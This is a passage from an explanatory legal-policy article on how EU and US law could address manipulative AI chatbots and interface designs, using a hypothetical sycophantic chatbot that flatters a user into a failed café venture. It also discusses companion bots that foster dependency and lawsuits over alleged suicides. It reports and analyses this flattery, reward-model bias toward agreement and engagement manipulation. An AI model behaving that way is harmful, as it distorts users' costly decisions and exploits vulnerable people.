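| Material distortion of behaviour | Experiments with sycophantic and neutral answers | She would have opened the café anyway |
| Significant harm | Her bank records | The café failed because of its rent |

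The developer's training records would be the best evidence of a technique. A reward model that favoured agreement with users' mistakes, as publicly available reward models sometimes did in Shapira and colleagues' tests, would show that training had encouraged the flattery. Showing that the chatbot told no lies wouldn't help the developer much. The Commission points to consumer cases in which the EU's Court of Justice held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

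The case would be weakest on material distortion. The authority has to prove only that the chatbot is capable of leading someone to part with money they would otherwise have kept, not that it did so to this particular woman. The research doesn't settle whether the chatbot is capable of this. The live chats in Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophantic advice had no neutral comparison, and the developer could cite Conlon and Schwardmann's more favourable results for an ordinary chatbot. Neither study followed anyone through three months of planning a business.

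The authority would also have to decide whose behaviour to examine. The usual benchmark is the average person in the affected group, who may be unharmed if only 2% of users are susceptible. The Commission lets authorities look at specific individuals instead when the manipulation is highly personalised. It also cites a 2024 judgment which held that the law's "average consumer" may have cognitive biases.

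Losing €40,000 is a significant harm for most people. But cafés fail for many reasons, and the Commission excludes harm from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control. The authority might do better to argue from statistics. Suppose that 1% of users with such plans would lose their savings anyway, and that flattery raises this to 1.1%. Among a million such users, 1,000 more would lose €40,000 each, €40 million in total. Yet the risk to any one user has risen by only 0.1 percentage points, and the guidelines give no figure for "reasonably likely".

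Detecting that increase would require following about 160,000 users with the flattering version and another 160,000 without it until the money was gone, which in practice only the company could do.

### The dispute over the harm threshold

Critics object that the threshold excludes the harms people are least likely to notice. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that harm can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to count. The final Act partly addresses this objection, since its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, but it offers little when small losses are spread across many people, such as 100,000 customers who have each lost €150.

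Defenders of the threshold reply that advertisers, teachers and doctors all influence people, often by appealing to emotion. With a lower threshold, an authority might fine a music app for matching songs to a listener's mood, or a companion app for being likeable. The Commission gives both as examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It also argues that the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

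The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, has no threshold of significant harm. An authority has to show that a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision about a product that she wouldn't otherwise have made. Ordinary advertising has continued under the directive, which suggests that defenders of a significant-harm threshold exaggerate the risks of going without one in consumer sales.

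Defenders of the threshold have a stronger case for advice. Almost any useful answer to "should I leave my job?" might change someone's decision, and there is no agreed standard for how encouraging a fair answer should be. Without the threshold, a company would have good reason to make its chatbot refuse such questions.

### Duties to look for risks

Other EU rules push companies to look for risks before anyone has proved harm. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, lists four risks that developers always have to assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

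The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A sycophantic chatbot reaches a large population, but "strategic" poorly describes behaviour that nobody planned. A developer could test how well its model persuades people when instructed to, and never measure how the model affects them without that instruction. The Code also directs developers to look for other large-scale risks, which could include sycophancy, but it doesn't require them to test for it. Developers that sign the Code agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, which gives the office evidence it would otherwise have to demand.

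Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from using designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't require significant harm, but it excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. A shop that sells only its own sofas isn't an online platform, so the article doesn't apply to it.

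Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommender systems. The Commission can act against a company for a poor assessment without identifying anyone the system harmed.

Article 40 lets approved researchers request these companies' internal data to study such risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. The rules list A/B test results among the data researchers can request. These results could help with the central problem in the café case, because a past A/B test already contains the comparison group that outsiders lack. But researchers must specify the data they want, and a company can object that releasing it would expose trade secrets or create security risks. A standalone chatbot is covered only if it counts as a very large platform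 or search engine.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

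Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the DSA's, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would apply to every trader with an online interface. An authority could therefore examine the furniture shop's page without proving intent or significant harm. It would still have to show a material distortion, and the effect of one high price might be too weak to qualify. It wouldn't have to show distortion for ten deceptive designs that the proposal bans in all circumstances, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse.

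The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could then apply to a chatbot that uses flattery to keep people talking, even if they never pay for anything. It probably wouldn't cover the woman's decision to open a café, because that wasn't a decision about the developer's product.

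Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises this for leaving the work to users. She reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to have to opt in.

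Her criticism applies even more strongly to influence that users don't notice. Someone tired of autoplay can look for the switch, but a reader has no reason to turn off an answer that seems fair.

The two commentaries also differ on vulnerable consumers. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the proposal adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Many such states would be too mild to meet the proposed test. Severe loneliness might meet it, in which case the proposal would go further than Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

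The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. So the Commission added up small losses to argue for a new law, although its guidelines on the AI Act make it hard for an authority to do the same in an enforcement case.

A separate proposal from September 2026, the KIDS Act, would protect children who use chatbots. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and chatbots generally couldn't reuse information from a child's earlier conversations. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely, tells her it missed her and invites her back. Each message seems harmless,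 but months of them could make her dependent. He also notes that the rule doesn't expressly address training, where a model can learn to sound like a friend. The ban on memory has a safety exception because a chatbot that forgets everything might miss that a child had mentioned suicide the night before.

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

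### United States law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A case over the 100,000 customers who lost €150 each would therefore have a better chance of succeeding under this test than under the AI Act.

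People can't easily avoid an influence they don't notice, which also favours the FTC, but a shop could reply that its customers were free to scroll down and compare prices. Sycophancy raises a different problem, because the same policy statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A deception case requires a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and praise such as "Your café is a brilliant idea" sounds more like an opinion than a claim about a product.

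State laws on companion chatbots mostly don't raise these questions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the companion is an AI, though California requires disclosure only where a reasonable person might think it was human. An official can check whether a company meets these requirements without proving what a chatbot did to anyone's judgement. An early version of California's bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that provision.

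Courts have come closer to judging the designs themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims about design defects. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the son's death. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had fostered their son's dependence on it and encouraged his suicide. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child.

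These lawsuits all began with severe harm that a family or the user had noticed.

### The evidence regulators have used

Regulators have relied heavily on companies' own records. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. The Commission drew on the company's risk assessments and internal data, as well as published research and interviews with experts. TikTok disputed the finding. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for a deceptive design that let anyone buy a "verified" badge and partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

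In the United States, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC had quoted internal documents in which staff discussed the unwanted subscriptions. In its earlier case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, the FTC cited more than a million user complaints about unwanted charges, along with warnings from employees. Epic agreed to pay $245 million.

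Amazon's staff had discussed the problem in writing, and Epic's customers could see the charges on their bank statements. A company that exploits a bias by accident may have no such documents and receive no complaints. Its A/B tests might still contain evidence, but an investigator would have to know which outcome to look for, and the company may have recorded only sales.

The FTC has started to ask for more useful records. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The orders were for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They can bring out measurements that a company has kept private, but not effects that it never measured.
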